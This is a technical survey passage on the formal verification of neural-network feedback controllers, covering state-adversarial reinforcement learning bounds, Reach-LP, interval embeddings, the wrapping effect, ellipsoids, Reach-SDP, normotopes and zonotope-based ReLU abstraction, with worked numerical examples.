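*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) allows the agent's observation to be perturbed at every step. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of permitted observations for each state s. The adversary picks an observation from B(s), the agent acts on it, and the next state depends on that action and the true s. This is the control loop with sensor noise, plus a reward.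 *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that this differs from the older robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain.

An ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but when an adversary can alter the observations, a random policy can outperform every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best in every state. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary that swaps the observations reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

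They also prove that the loss from the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within any B(s). The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward, where γ is the per-step discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 19,802. The total discounted reward can vary by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.01. The bound is more useful as a reason to penalise such changes during training, which is how the paper applies it.

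In the experiments, B(s) was a maximum-norm ball around the normalised state. With a radius of 0.075 on a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary controller's reward from 5,271 to 884. For a controller trained with the penalty, which was computed with the help of linear relaxation, the reward fell from 6,401 to 4,690. The rewards under attack are not guaranteed minimums, because a better attack could reduce them further. For example, on another task, the ordinary controller's reward was 4,589 under an older attack but 914 under one of the paper's new attacks.

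Later work keeps the same setting and mostly changes the training or the bound. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains against a learned adversary, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) offers a newer training method. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) derives bounds for networks with some weights removed. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies lower bounds on the expected utility of the total reward and finds that risk-averse training generally raises them, especially when the permitted perturbation is large.

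A bound on reward does not determine which states the system visits, so it cannot replace a reachable set. But some of the same tools can compute the action bounds that reachability analysis needs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses auto_LiRPA, a linear relaxation library, to bound each component of the action over all permitted observations. A reachability method then has to propagate those bounds through the plant.

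### Reach-LP step by step

Reach-LP does this for a linear plant, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with measurement y(t) = x(t) + v(t). Given a box, another norm ball or a polytope that contains the current state, it computes one face of the next set at a time:

1. Widen the state set by the sensor noise to get every measurement the network might receive. For two boxes, the radii simply add.
2. Run CROWN on the widened set. This gives a lower and an upper linear function of y for each control.
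3. Choose a direction ℓ, perpendicular to the face. The aim is an upper bound on ℓ·x(t+1), in which the control uⱼ has the coefficient (Bᵀℓ)ⱼ.
4. Replace uⱼ by its upper function if this coefficient is positive, and by its lower function if it is negative.
5. Substitute y = x + v, which leaves a linear expression in x, v and w. Set each noise component to its upper or lower limit, whichever makes the expression larger.
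6. Maximise what remains over the current state set, with the dual norm for a norm ball or a linear program for a polytope.

The smallest value in that direction is found the same way, with upper and lower swapped. A box needs one direction per coordinate. For the disturbance in step 5, the sign of each entry of ℓ determines which limit to take. The formula in the paper uses the signs of Bᵀℓ instead. This appears to be a misprint, because Bᵀℓ has one entry per control rather than one per state.

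A plant with one state shows the steps in numbers. Let x(t+1) = x + u + w, with x between 0.9 and 1.1, |v| ≤ 0.05 and |w| ≤ 0.02. The measurement then lies between 0.85 and 1.15. Suppose CROWN finds that u is within 0.05 of −0.5y on that range. The upper bound on the next state is the maximum of

x − 0.5(x + v) + 0.05 + w = 0.5x − 0.5v + 0.05 + w

which is 0.55 + 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.645. The lower bound is 0.355. An analysis that first computes the range of u, −0.625 to −0.375, and then adds it to the range of x gets 0.255 to 0.745. That interval is 1.7 times as wide, because it combines the largest state with the control meant for the smallest.

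The difference grows much larger over several steps. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) repeated the point-mass test with a method that uses CROWN but bounds the controls separately. After five steps, that method's excess area was 654,556 times the area of the sampled box, compared with 1,590 times for Reach-LP. Both methods took about 0.02 seconds.

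Real actuators have limits, and clipping the control to those limits is another nonlinear operation. Reach-LP reproduces the clipping exactly by adding two ReLU layers to the end of the network. CROWN must then relax these layers too, which can loosen the bounds.

In the same paper, computing the sets with the dual norm took 0.017 seconds on the point mass, compared with 0.229 seconds with a linear-program solver. On a quadrotor with six state variables, it took 0.11 seconds, compared with 2.375 seconds with the solver. Both methods produced the same sets.

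### More faces and more dimensions

Step 3 works for any direction, so Reach-LP can also enclose the next set in a polytope with faces chosen in advance. Everett and colleagues compared a box, which has four faces in the plane, with polytopes of 8 and 35 faces. They found that more faces give smaller sets but take proportionally longer, so 35 faces should take about nine times as long as four. The dual-norm shortcut also doesn't apply when these polytopes are the input to the next step.

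The benefit of adding faces depends on the set being enclosed. The smallest square around a disc has 27 percent more area than the disc, a regular octagon has 5.5 percent more, and a regular polygon with 35 sides has 0.3 percent more. Most of the gain comes from the first few added faces. But in six dimensions, covering all directions as evenly as an octagon does in the plane takes a great many faces. Everett and colleagues note that choosing better directions could also improve the method.

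In the quadrotor test with sensor noise and disturbances, the boxes stayed close enough to the simulated states to be useful over all 12 steps. The older semidefinite method does not guarantee bounds under this kind of noise. The test used Euler's method to approximate the continuous motion in discrete steps, so the proof does not cover the approximation error or the states between samples.

Boxes are also practical for systems so large that more detailed shapes would hardly be usable. Everett and colleagues used boxes to bound all 270 state variables of a model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds.

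For nonlinear plants, Li and colleagues treat the plant and the network as a single computation. Their tool bounds each coordinate of the next state over a box or polytope, then uses the resulting box as the input for the next step.

### Interval methods and mixed monotone embedding

Interval methods store only the lower and upper corners of the state set. If the plant is monotone, meaning that raising any initial state variable or disturbance never lowers any state variable later, two ordinary simulations are enough to bound the reachable states. The trajectory from the lower corner with the lowest disturbances stays below all others, and the trajectory from the upper corner with the highest disturbances stays above them. *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for interval reachability, notes that this gives the tightest possible box.

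Most systems are not monotone, but one can usually separate their increasing and decreasing effects. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate −x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁, so the state circles the origin. A larger x₂ pushes x₁ down. The lower limit of x₁ therefore has to move with the upper limit of x₂:

- lower x₁ changes at the rate −(upper x₂)
- upper x₁ changes at the rate −(lower x₂)
- lower x₂ changes at the rate lower x₁
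- upper x₂ changes at the rate upper x₁

The general version uses a decomposition function d(x, x̂), where x and x̂ are two copies of the state. When x = x̂, d equals the true rate of change. Its i-th component must not decrease when the other coordinates of x grow, and must not increase when any coordinate of x̂ grows. The first condition leaves out xᵢ because a trajectory can cross a limit on xᵢ only from the face where xᵢ equals that limit. The lower corner of the box then moves at the rate d(lower, upper) and the upper corner at the rate d(upper, lower), with disturbances split in the same way. These equations form the mixed monotone embedding, a system with 2n variables. A single trajectory of this system encloses every trajectory of the original one that starts in the initial box.

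*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) adds the network to the embedding by using CROWN at each sampling instant to compute linear bounds on the controls over the current box. For a lower bound on a control, positive coefficients multiply the lower corner and negative ones the upper corner, which is equivalent to the dual-norm formula for a box. The embedding then uses these bounds until the next sample. The paper proves that the width of the box can grow exponentially over time, depending on how strongly the closed loop spreads states apart, how wide the initial box was and how loose the network bounds are.

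*immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) is a toolbox built on JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. It converts ordinary functions into interval versions, runs many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor, and can compute derivatives of the bounds. An optimiser can use those derivatives to adjust a controller until the bounds meet a requirement, and the paper does this for a swinging pendulum.

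### The wrapping effect

Boxes represent added independent noise exactly, because the Minkowski sum of two boxes is a box. They lose precision when the dynamics rotate the set. If a plant rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step and the initial set is a square of half-width 1, the box around the rotated square has twice the square's area. The next step rotates that whole box, including corners the system can never reach.

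| Step | True area | Half-width of the box | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the computed box has 256 times its area. This growth from repeated re-enclosure is called the wrapping effect.

Shorter steps widen the box even more. In the embedding of the circling system above, the widths of x₁ and x₂ each grow at a rate equal to the other, so both grow exponentially. After one full turn, the box is 535 times as wide as the first one, compared with 16 times for the 45-degree steps.

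Stable systems suffer too. Consider the point mass from the Reach-LP tests, with position p and velocity s, under the linear controller u = −0.4p − s. The closed loop is

p(t+1) = 0.8 p(t) + 0.5 s(t)

s(t+1) = −0.4 p(t)

The area of the true reachable set shrinks to a fifth at every step. The radii of a new box depend only on the absolute values of the coefficients. A box with radius 1 in position and 0.4 in velocity gives a new position radius of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and a new velocity radius of 0.4. The box never shrinks, even though there is no noise and the bounds on the controller are exact. An analysis with boxes alone could not show that this system converges.

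Rotating a Euclidean ball doesn't enlarge it, but the ball fails in the same example because the plant stretches it in one direction, and the smallest ball containing the result is half a percent larger than the previous ball. Norm balls whose shape matrix is updated with the plant dynamics avoid this growth.

Without control, the point mass has no negative coefficients, so it is monotone, and re-boxing at every step gives the same box as enclosing the true set once at the end. A stabilising controller typically adds negative coefficients because it has to counteract errors, so the wrapping effect is hard to avoid in feedback loops.

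Better bounds on the network do not remove the error that comes from passing boxes from step to step. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) computes the tightest box after one step for controllers with a special ReLU architecture, in polynomial time for a fixed number of state variables. Over several steps, these boxes still only approximate the reachable set, with an error that depends on the plant and the numerical tolerance but not on the controller. The tool was up to 5,000 times faster than NNV, a general verifier, and its boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. All the test networks had the special architecture, so the comparison does not carry over to ordinary controllers.

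Tracking a few extra quantities can limit this growth with little extra computation. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) develops earlier work that adds redundant variables, such as combinations of the existing ones, and uses their intervals to tighten the others. In the 45-degree example, adding (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is enough. Each rotation turns the old variables into the new ones and back, up to sign, so the four intervals describe the rotating square exactly and the growth disappears. The useful combinations are less obvious for a real plant, and the paper aims to let engineers test many candidates quickly.

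## Ellipsoids and norm balls that change shape

A Euclidean ball could not follow the stretching in the point-mass example, but an ellipsoid stores it in a matrix:

E(c, Q) = { x : (x − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ 1 }

An ellipsoid is described by its centre c and a symmetric positive definite matrix Q, and the lengths of its half-axes are the square roots of Q's eigenvalues. In n dimensions, c and Q together take n(n + 3)/2 numbers, as Halder (2018) notes in *On the Parameterized Computation of Minimum Volume Outer Ellipsoid of Minkowski Sum*. For six state variables that is 27 numbers, compared with 12 for a box, and the count stays the same however long the analysis runs.

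### Mapping and adding ellipsoids

Every point of the ellipsoid has the form c + Q^(1/2) v, with v in the unit ball. The dual-norm formula then gives the support function:

ρ(ℓ) = ℓ·c + √(ℓᵀQℓ)

Multiplying the ellipsoid E(c, Q) by a matrix M gives exactly E(Mc, MQMᵀ). For the point mass under its linear controller, the ellipse therefore shrinks as fast as the true set, whereas the box never shrank.

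Adding noise is harder. Support functions add under a Minkowski sum, so for ellipsoids centred at the origin the result is √(ℓᵀQ₁ℓ) + √(ℓᵀQ₂ℓ). Unless Q₁ is a multiple of Q₂, no single matrix Q makes √(ℓᵀQℓ) equal to this in every direction, so the sum is not an ellipsoid. The usual remedy is an outer ellipsoid with a free parameter β > 0:

Q(β) = (1 + 1/β) Q₁ + (1 + β) Q₂

To see that the outer ellipsoid contains the sum, let a and b be the two square roots. Then (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and 2ab ≤ a²/β + βb². Equality holds when a/b = β, so the outer ellipsoid touches the true sum in any direction where the ratio is β. An analyst concerned with one unsafe wall can choose β to make the bound exact in that direction.

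Otherwise β can minimise the overall size. The sum of the squared half-axes is smallest at β = √(trace Q₁ / trace Q₂). For the smallest volume, β has to solve

Σᵢ (1 − β²λᵢ)/(1 + βλᵢ) = 0

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Q₁⁻¹Q₂. Halder proves that this equation has exactly one positive solution and gives iterations that find it faster than semidefinite programming. With more than two ellipsoids, the usual minimum-trace formula may give an ellipsoid that does not touch the true sum, so it cannot be the smallest, according to *Generalized Outer Bounds on the Finite Geometric Sum of Ellipsoids* (2020). Minimising the volume over a family with one parameter per ellipsoid is a convex problem, and *Convex Reformulation of Minkowski-Sum Outer Approximation for Matrix Ellipsoids in Data-Driven Control* (2026) extends this approach to ellipsoids of matrices.

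The excess depends on how different the shapes are. For one ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1 and another with half-axes 1 and 2, the best outer ellipse is a circle of radius 3.16, with about 6 percent more area than the true sum. If both ellipses shrink to perpendicular line segments, the sum becomes a square, and the smallest circle around it has 57 percent more area. An analysis with fresh noise adds some excess of this kind at every step, which is probably why ellipsoids did so badly in Althoff's water-tank test.

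### Reach-SDP

A network's output set is not an ellipsoid either. For linear plants, *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) looks directly for a set that contains the next states of the whole closed loop, instead of propagating an ellipsoid layer by layer. This is the slower semidefinite method from the point-mass comparison.

The method describes everything by quadratic inequalities:

- **Input set.** An ellipsoid is already one quadratic inequality. For a polytope with faces aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the product (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)(bⱼ − aⱼ·x) is never negative inside the set, for any pair of faces. Boxes and zonotopes also work.
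- **Activation functions.** For a ReLU with input z and output s, the conditions s ≥ 0, s ≥ z and s(s − z) = 0 hold together exactly when s = max(0, z). Because the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, any two neurons also satisfy (sⱼ − sᵢ)² ≤ (sⱼ − sᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).
- **Output set.** The user chooses either an ellipsoid or a polytope with fixed face directions. Its size is unknown, and so are the ellipsoid's centre and orientation.

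All these expressions use one long vector containing the state, the output of every neuron, and the number 1. The method multiplies the input and network expressions by weights, chosen so that each weighted expression is at least 0 whenever the state is in the input set and the neuron outputs are those the network computes for that state. It then adds an output expression that is at most 0 exactly when the next state is in the output set. If the total is at most 0 for every vector, the output expression must be at most 0 for every next state reachable from the input set, so the output set is sound.

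A quadratic expression is at most 0 everywhere exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming optimises under such conditions, finding the weights and the smallest output set together. It uses one program for an ellipsoid, or one per face for a polytope.

Much of the tightness comes from the inequalities between pairs of neurons. In the earlier network F = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the inputs to the two neurons always differ by 1, so the pair inequality becomes F² ≤ F, which gives 0 ≤ F ≤ 1. CROWN gave the same range for x between −1 and 1, but this bound holds for all x. The method also puts the state in the same vector as the neurons, so it does not pair a state with a control the network would never output there.

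Unlike CROWN, this approach requires a matrix with a row for every neuron in the network. Hu and colleagues' quadrotor example has six state variables, three controls and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two extra ReLUs per control for the actuator limits, the matrix has 77 rows, and the 70 ReLUs form 2,415 pairs. A third hidden layer of the same width would raise these numbers to 109 rows and 5,151 pairs, and solving time grows much faster than either.

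The quadrotor's initial states formed an ellipsoid with half-axes of 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity. Ellipsoids were tight enough to prove that it reached a target region within one second, in ten steps, without breaking its limits. For a point mass with two state variables, polytopes with eight faces were also enough to prove the required property. The paper recommends ellipsoids in higher dimensions because good face directions for polytopes are hard to choose there.

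Standard quadratic constraints for smooth activation functions can be loose because they use only general properties, such as the range of slopes. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead fit quadratic inequalities to sample points over each neuron's actual range. An inequality that holds at the samples may fail between them, so a separate algebraic check must confirm it over the whole range before it is used in the semidefinite program. For ReLU, whose quadratic description is already exact for a single neuron, they tighten the neuron ranges and use the links between neurons.

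### Letting the shape follow the dynamics

The shape can also change continuously as the plant moves. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, define a set by inequalities whose parameters vary over time, and call it a parametope. The most useful special case is a norm ball with a matrix inside the norm, which they later named a normotope:

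{ x : ‖H(x − c)‖ ≤ y }

The centre c follows an ordinary trajectory of the system. The invertible matrix H sets the shape and orientation, and y sets the size. With the Euclidean norm, the set is an ellipsoid with Q = y²(HᵀH)⁻¹.

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the deviation d = x − c also changes at the rate Ad. By the product rule,

d/dt (H d) = (dH/dt) d + H A d = (dH/dt + HA) d

Choosing dH/dt = −HA makes the right side zero for every d. Hd and its norm then stay constant along each trajectory, so y never has to change, and the computed set is exactly the reachable set. This rule is the adjoint equation, which moves the directions used to measure the set so that they cancel the motion of the states.

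In the circling system, where the interval box grew 535-fold in one turn, the adjoint equation rotates the square with the states, so the square returns to its starting position at its original size.

For a nonlinear system dx/dt = f(x), let J be the matrix of derivatives of f at the centre, and set dH/dt = −HJ. This cancels the motion to first order. To bound the remainder, the method computes a set of matrices M such that every f(x) − f(c) equals M(x − c) for some M in the set. Writing z = H(x − c), the deviation obeys

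dz/dt = H(M − J)H⁻¹ z

The question is how fast the norm of z can grow. The logarithmic norm answers it:

μ(B) = limit of (‖I + hB‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0

This is the largest relative growth rate of ‖z‖ when dz/dt = Bz. For the Euclidean norm it is the largest eigenvalue of (B + Bᵀ)/2. For the maximum norm, one takes each row's diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries, and picks the largest total. The size of the set then follows

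dy/dt = max over i of μ(H(Mᵢ − J)H⁻¹) · y

where the Mᵢ are the corners of the matrix set. Checking the corners is enough because μ is convex. A disturbance adds a further term for the largest push it can give, measured after multiplication by H.

A system with one state variable shows what remains after the cancellation. If f(x) = x², then f(x) − f(c) = (x + c)(x − c), so M = x + c and J = 2c. The difference M − J is x − c, which is at most the current radius r. So y grows at a relative rate of r, which is 1 percent per unit of time for a radius of 0.01 and 10 percent for a radius of 0.1. The adjoint rule works well for small sets and gets worse as they grow.

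H can also change in other ways, provided that y changes to compensate. The general growth rate is the largest value of μ((dH/dt)H⁻¹ + HMᵢH⁻¹) over i. If H stays fixed at the identity in the circling system, the growth rate in the maximum norm is 1, which over a time of 2π gives the same factor of e^(2π) ≈ 535.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the adjoint rule on the Van der Pol oscillator, a system with two state variables that settles into a repeating loop. They used parallelograms with a separate limit for each side. Computing slightly more than one loop took 0.00763 seconds after compilation, and the computed set passed completely through the initial one, which they take as verifying that the loop is stable. For a robot arm with four state variables, they computed ellipsoids over 10 units of time, which took 18.6 seconds because the program solved a small semidefinite problem with 64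 corner matrices at each of 1,000 steps.

These runs used ordinary numerical integrators to solve the equations for c, H and y. The guarantee applies to the exact solution, so a strict proof would also have to bound the integration error.

### Optimising the shape

The freedom in choosing H turns the reachability problem into a problem of controlling H. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) adds a correction to the adjoint rule and looks for the correction that gives the smallest volume at the final time. Each iteration simulates the set forward, works backwards to find how changes in H over time affect the final volume, and updates the correction. The user can stop after any iteration that reaches the final time and still have a valid over-approximation.

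On a robot arm, the initial ellipsoid had 39 times the volume of the largest one in an earlier comparison. In the first iterations the sets diverged before the final time, but after five iterations they reached it. Running 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds. The method computes the growth rate with an eigenvalue formula, which avoids solving a semidefinite program at every step.

A more strongly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator needed 1,500 iterations and 23.8 seconds. The plain adjoint rule did well at first, but its error then grew so quickly that it could not reach the final time of 7. The optimised shape let the set grow more early in the run so that it would be smaller at the end. A method that minimises the volume separately at each step would not find this tradeoff. However, a small final set helps little if the larger early sets touch an obstacle.

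Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, apply ellipsoidal normotopes to a simplified two-legged walker. They follow the ellipsoid through one step, find where it meets the surface representing the foot's impact, and apply the sudden change in velocity. If all the resulting states lie inside the initial ellipsoid, the model stays within the computed tube for every later step.

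The two 2025 papers do not test neural controllers, and the normotope theorem assumes smooth dynamics, but ReLU networks are not smooth. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) shows how to include the network when the shape stays fixed. It changes coordinates to z = Tx and adds a linear layer with weights T⁻¹ before the network. A network verifier can then bound the controls over a box in z, which is a tilted set in the original coordinates.

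Tilting a box can make it possible to prove that a system stays inside it. Suppose a force controls a mass with position p and velocity s. In any untilted box around the origin, some states at the highest position have positive velocity, so they leave the box whatever force the controller applies. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) shows how a change of coordinates can help, using the controller u = −2p − 3s as an example. In suitable coordinates, the closed loop separates into two variables that decay independently, so a system that starts in any box around the origin in those coordinates stays there.

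### When a norm ball is a zonotope

The tilted box has a second description. With the maximum norm, substituting z = H(x − c)/y into the definition of a normotope gives

{ c + yH⁻¹z : every zᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

This set consists of a centre plus combinations of the columns of yH⁻¹ with coefficients between −1 and 1, so it is a zonotope with n generators in n dimensions. It is a parallelotope, the n-dimensional version of a parallelogram, with 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners. Conversely, any zonotope with n linearly independent generators is a maximum-norm ball whose matrix H is the inverse of the generator matrix.

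So the choice between a norm ball and a zonotope depends partly on whether the ball may rotate and how many generators the set may have. A linear map keeps the number of generators at n, but independent noise can add more. For example, the sum of a square and an equal square rotated by 45 degrees is a regular octagon, which needs four generators. A normotope has to cover it with a parallelogram, and a square aligned with either of the originals has 21 percent more area than the octagon.

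Ellipsotopes include both ellipsoids and zonotopes. *Ellipsotopes* (Kousik, Dai and Gao, 2021) defines a set by a centre and generators, with the generators' coefficients divided into groups that each have a norm of at most 1. A single group under the Euclidean norm gives an ellipsoid, and a separate group for each coefficient gives a zonotope. Listing the generators of two ellipsotopes together, while keeping their groups separate, gives their exact sum, so an ellipsoid and a box can be added exactly. Linear equations on the coefficients make intersections exact as well, and checking whether an intersection is empty remains a convex problem.

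Every sum adds generators, so a long analysis still has to merge some ellipsoids with the outer formula above. Kousik and colleagues found that a parameter close to 1 was usually best, and used that value as a shortcut for choosing which pair to merge.

One test of ellipsotopes used a rectangular robot with Gaussian position errors, which suits a set that can combine flat and curved shapes. Over a 12.7-second path, the ellipsotopes covered 111 square metres, compared with 153 for zonotopes and 178 for ellipsoids. Collision checking took 1.73 seconds with ellipsotopes, 1.08 with zonotopes and 1.37 with ellipsoids. In a separate fault-detection test with ellipsoidal noise, ellipsotopes detected a faulty model after an average of 27 steps. Constrained zonotopes needed 59 steps with 8 or 14 generators for the noise and missed the fault with three, while plain ellipsoids never detected it.

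## Zonotopes

A normotope with the maximum norm has exactly n generators in n dimensions, which is why it could not fit the octagon. A general zonotope can have any number of generators. With centre c and generators g₁, …, gₖ, it is the set

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ : every αᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

A zonotope is the Minkowski sum of the line segments defined by its generators, shifted to c. A box has one generator along each axis. The order of a zonotope is k/n, so a box or parallelogram has order 1 and the octagon has order 2.

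### Exact maps and sums

Multiplying a point of Z by a matrix M gives Mc + α₁Mg₁ + … + αₖMgₖ. The image is therefore another zonotope, with centre Mc and generators Mgᵢ, and each point keeps its coefficients αᵢ. Adding an independent zonotope means adding the two centres and combining the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact. Althoff and Frehse, in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, count 2mn(k + 1) arithmetic operations for a map with an m-by-n matrix and only n for a sum.

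This removes the wrapping effect in the point-mass example, where the closed loop was p(t+1) = 0.8p(t) + 0.5s(t) and s(t+1) = −0.4p(t). The box with radii 1 and 0.4 never shrank. As a zonotope, the same initial set has generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.4), and the loop maps them as follows:

| Step | Generators | Largest position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 0.4) | 1 and 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.4) and (0.2, 0) | 1 and 0.4 |
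| 2 | (0.44, −0.32) and (0.16, −0.08) | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.192, −0.176) and (0.088, −0.064) | 0.28 and 0.24 |

Noise adds generators to the zonotope. If a system with six state variables starts in a box and a new box of disturbances acts on it at every step, the zonotope has 306 generators after 50 steps and takes 1,842 numbers to store. Written as a polytope, the same set could have up to 2·C(306, 5) facets, about 43 billion. In long runs, tools still have to occasionally replace the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

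The support function follows directly from the definition. For a direction a,

a·x = a·c + α₁(a·g₁) + … + αₖ(a·gₖ)

The coefficients fill a maximum-norm ball of radius 1, so the dual-norm formula gives

ρ(a) = a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₖ|

The smallest value is a·c minus the same sum. For the zonotope with 306 generators, one evaluation takes fewer than 4,000 operations, while solving a linear program over billions of faces would be infeasible.

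### Origins in linear reachability

Kühn used zonotopes to control numerical error in dynamical systems in 1998, and Combastel based a state observer on them in 2003. Girard's reachability algorithm followed in 2005. According to JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm Using Zonotopes*, the algorithm handles linear systems dx/dt = Ax + u, where the input u is unknown but bounded in the maximum norm.

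Over a time step δ, the system without input multiplies the state by the matrix exp(Aδ). A proof also has to cover the times in between, so the algorithm needs a set containing both the initial zonotope and its image. The convex hull of the two is generally not a zonotope. Althoff and Frehse's formula encloses it in a zonotope with centre (c + c′)/2, where c and c′ are the centres of the initial zonotope and its image. Each generator g and its image g′ give two new generators, (g + g′)/2 and (g − g′)/2, and (c − c′)/2 is added as one more. The algorithm then enlarges the result to allow for the input and for the curvature of the trajectories. Later time intervals need only the two exact operations, multiplication by exp(Aδ) and a sum with the effect of the input.

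Althoff and Frehse show that a zonotope representing the accumulated effect of the input takes fewer operations to compute than even a bounding box computed from support functions, and is tighter. By their formulas, the bounding box takes about a third more operations in high dimensions if the inputs form a box. They recommend support functions for the initial set, which is often not a zonotope in systems that switch between modes.

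### The direction the controller reads

Suppose two cars get their positions from the same satellite signals, so that their errors x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal. A zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1) describes this:

x₁ = α₁ + 0.1α₂

x₂ = α₁ − 0.1α₂

The smallest box around the zonotope allows ±1.1 for each error and has six times the area. How much the extra area matters depends on what the network computes from the two numbers.

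| Neuron | Range on the zonotope | Range on the bounding box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | ±0.2 | ±2.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | ±2.0 | ±2.2 |

The shared error α₁ cancels in the difference, leaving only 0.2α₂. In the sum, the shared error doubles, and the box is only 10 percent too wide. The zonotope therefore helps greatly when the controller takes the gap between the cars as input, as in the cruise-control problem, but hardly helps when it takes their average position.

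### Through a ReLU layer

The image of a zonotope under ReLU is usually not a zonotope, so the method has to enclose it. The standard way comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. For a layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b, it works as follows:

1. Map the centre to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg.
2. For each neuron, add up the absolute values of its entries in all the generators. Its input z ranges from l, the centre value minus this sum, to u, the centre value plus the sum.
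3. If l ≥ 0, leave the neuron's entries as they are. If u ≤ 0, set them all to zero. Both cases are exact.
4. If l < 0 < u, multiply the neuron's entries by λ = u/(u − l) and add μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) to its centre. Then append a new generator that has μ in this neuron's position and zero everywhere else.

Step 4 replaces ReLU(z) with λz + μ + μβ, where β is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. With β = 1 this is λ(z − l), the line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph. With β = −1 it is λz, a parallel line through the kink at the origin. The graph lies between the two lines, so for each z, some value of β gives the exact output.

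Other values of the slope λ also give a valid pair of parallel lines. For slopes below u/(u − l), the area between the lines is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ rises. For slopes above that value, the area is λ(−l)(u − l), which rises with λ. Singh and colleagues therefore choose λ = u/(u − l), which gives the smallest area for a single neuron, −ul. Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would take too much computation.

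Each layer can add up to one generator per neuron. Singh and colleagues observed that verification took longer for larger input sets, which make more neurons unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses this method, adding one generator per unstable neuron.

Now let a neuron compute ReLU(d), where d = x₁ − x₂ = 0.2α₂ is the difference from the example. Here l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. The output is

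p = 0.1α₂ + 0.05 + 0.05β₁

which ranges from −0.1 to 0.2. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the true range is 0 to 0.2. Plain interval arithmetic, given the same input range, gets this exactly right. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the parallelogram has a smaller area than the box an interval method would use, but that neither contains the other, because only the parallelogram includes negative outputs.

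For the neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, the zonotope does worse than intervals because its output range after the ReLU is wider. The zonotope gives −1 to 2, while intervals starting from the bounding box give 0 to 2.2.

The slanted shape helps when later layers combine neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes q = ReLU(−d), represented as −0.1α₂ + 0.05 + 0.05β₂. The next layer might compute p + q, which equals |d|, or p − q, which equals d.

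| Quantity | True range | Zonotope | Intervals, given d within ±0.2 | Intervals from the bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| p + q | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 4.4 |
| p − q | ±0.2 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 | ±2.2 |

In p + q, the α₂ terms cancel and the zonotope gives the exact range. In p − q, the α₂ terms add correctly, but the two error terms also add.

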